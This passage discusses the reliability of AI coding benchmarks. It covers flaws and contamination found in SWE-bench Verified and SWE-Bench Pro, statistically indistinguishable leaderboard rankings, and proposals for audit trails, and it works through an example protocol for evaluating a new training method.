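By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then carried out the audit described earlier and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently. That is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) divides most of the flaws into two kinds.

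In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail that the description left out. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one task described a single fault, but its tests also checked whether two others were fixed.

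OpenAI also had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the tasks, over as many as 15 turns. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had been trained on. On February 23, 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended that other developers do the same.

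Later scores support its concern. Paul reports a score of 93.9%, which leaves only about 30 failures, so that model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered the official fixes or guessed the unstated requirements. Either way, its score measures more than the ability to repair software.

The ranking had become unreliable as well. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed the official leaderboard as of July 30, 2026. The top two systems had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks, and none had solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 could distinguish them.

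Liu and colleagues compared systems next to each other in the ranking using McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one system solves and the other doesn't. Neighbouring systems typically differed on about 61 tasks and finished one task apart, which is roughly a 31–30 split. The split would have to be at least 39–22 to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differed significantly. On the full SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and systems of more varied ability, 14 of 23 pairs did.

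When OpenAI withdrew its support, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on that benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and retracted the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass, so the flaws could raise scores as well as lower them.

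### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would also publish the results of any audit, the tests' unstated requirements, the checks for leaks, and, if part of the benchmark is sounder than the rest, a second score on that part.

The second score can differ greatly from the first. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 22 of the 82 flawed ones. Without the flawed tasks, it has solved 378 of 418, so its score rises from 80% to 90.4%. Rankings can change too, as *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found after removing flagged tasks from several leaderboards.

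Outsiders can't calculate this score. OpenAI released its reviewers' labels for every task it screened in 2024, but according to Ganhotra, it did not say which tasks failed the 2026 audits. The cleaner score would also be too high, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the score would still include tasks that models pass with incomplete fixes.

Audits can also go wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five faults in a single auditing project, including one that the researchers introduced while repairing the project. The paper recommends that auditors publish a history of their mistakes and corrections.

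Many leaderboards lack even basic records. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified had a usable label for the model that produced the result. Angulo and colleagues offer a short disclosure form that allows "unknown" as an answer, so testers can say when they don't know what data a closed model was trained on.

Disclosure alone may not change much, though. Ganhotra notes that companies already add footnotes about memorisation to their scores but keep publishing the scores. They also report results on internal tests that outsiders cannot examine. Publishing the full trail would spoil a hidden test, but the test's keeper could show the trail to an independent auditor.

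### A protocol for one new method

Suppose a team invents Staircase, a training method that gives a coding model easy examples before hard ones. The team wants to know whether it works better than the usual random order. It uses three tests:

- **For daily work:** 500 public tasks, which anyone on the team may run as often as they like.
- **For choosing the final version:** 1,000 private tasks. The team picks the five best configurations of each method from its daily work, runs each once on these tasks and keeps the best.
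- **For the verdict:** 2,000 tasks based on faults that programmers report after the team has finished training. An outside group collects them and runs the test once, on its own computers. It has copies of the trained models, so the tasks never leave its hands.

Before the outside group runs the final test, the team gives it a dated document that fixes:

1. The claim, which is that Staircase solves more tasks than random order for this size of model, with the same data and computing.
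2. The tuning budget, which is 50 configurations for each method.
3. The harness, the scoring rule and five new random seeds per method.
4. The standard of proof, which is that the whole 95% interval for the difference must be above zero.
5. The rule for broken tasks. Two engineers remove them before seeing any scores and without knowing which method produced which answer.
6. A promise to publish the result, whatever it is.

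The results might be:

| Test | Staircase | Random order | What the authors may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | 58% | 52% | "We used this test to guide development." |
| Choosing the version | 56% | 52% | "We chose the version of each method that scored highest here." |
| Verdict | 54% | 51% | "On new tasks of this kind, Staircase solved 3 points more than random order (95% interval: 1 to 5)." |

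The lead shrinks because the team fitted Staircase to the first test and chose the luckiest versions on the second. The interval has to allow for chance in both the choice of tasks and the random seeds used in training. If the tasks contribute a standard error of 0.8 points and the seeds contribute 0.6, the combined standard error is √(0.8² + 0.6²), or 1.0 point, so the interval extends about two points either way.

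If the final lead had been one point, the interval would have run from −1 to 3. That result would support "We found no clear difference", but not "The methods are equally good", because a three-point advantage would still be possible.

The authors can also report that the Staircase models solved 54% of these tasks in this harness. They cannot claim that the models can do half of a programmer's work, since nobody has shown that the tasks represent that work. To claim that Staircase helps larger models, or helps with another kind of programming, they would need to have planned a separate final test of that claim.

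If the team finds a bug in its training code after seeing the verdict, it can fix the bug and run the 2,000 tasks again, as long as it publishes both results and says which came second. But the team now knows how its models did on those tasks, so it needs new tasks for a new verdict. It can add the old tasks to the set it uses for daily work.
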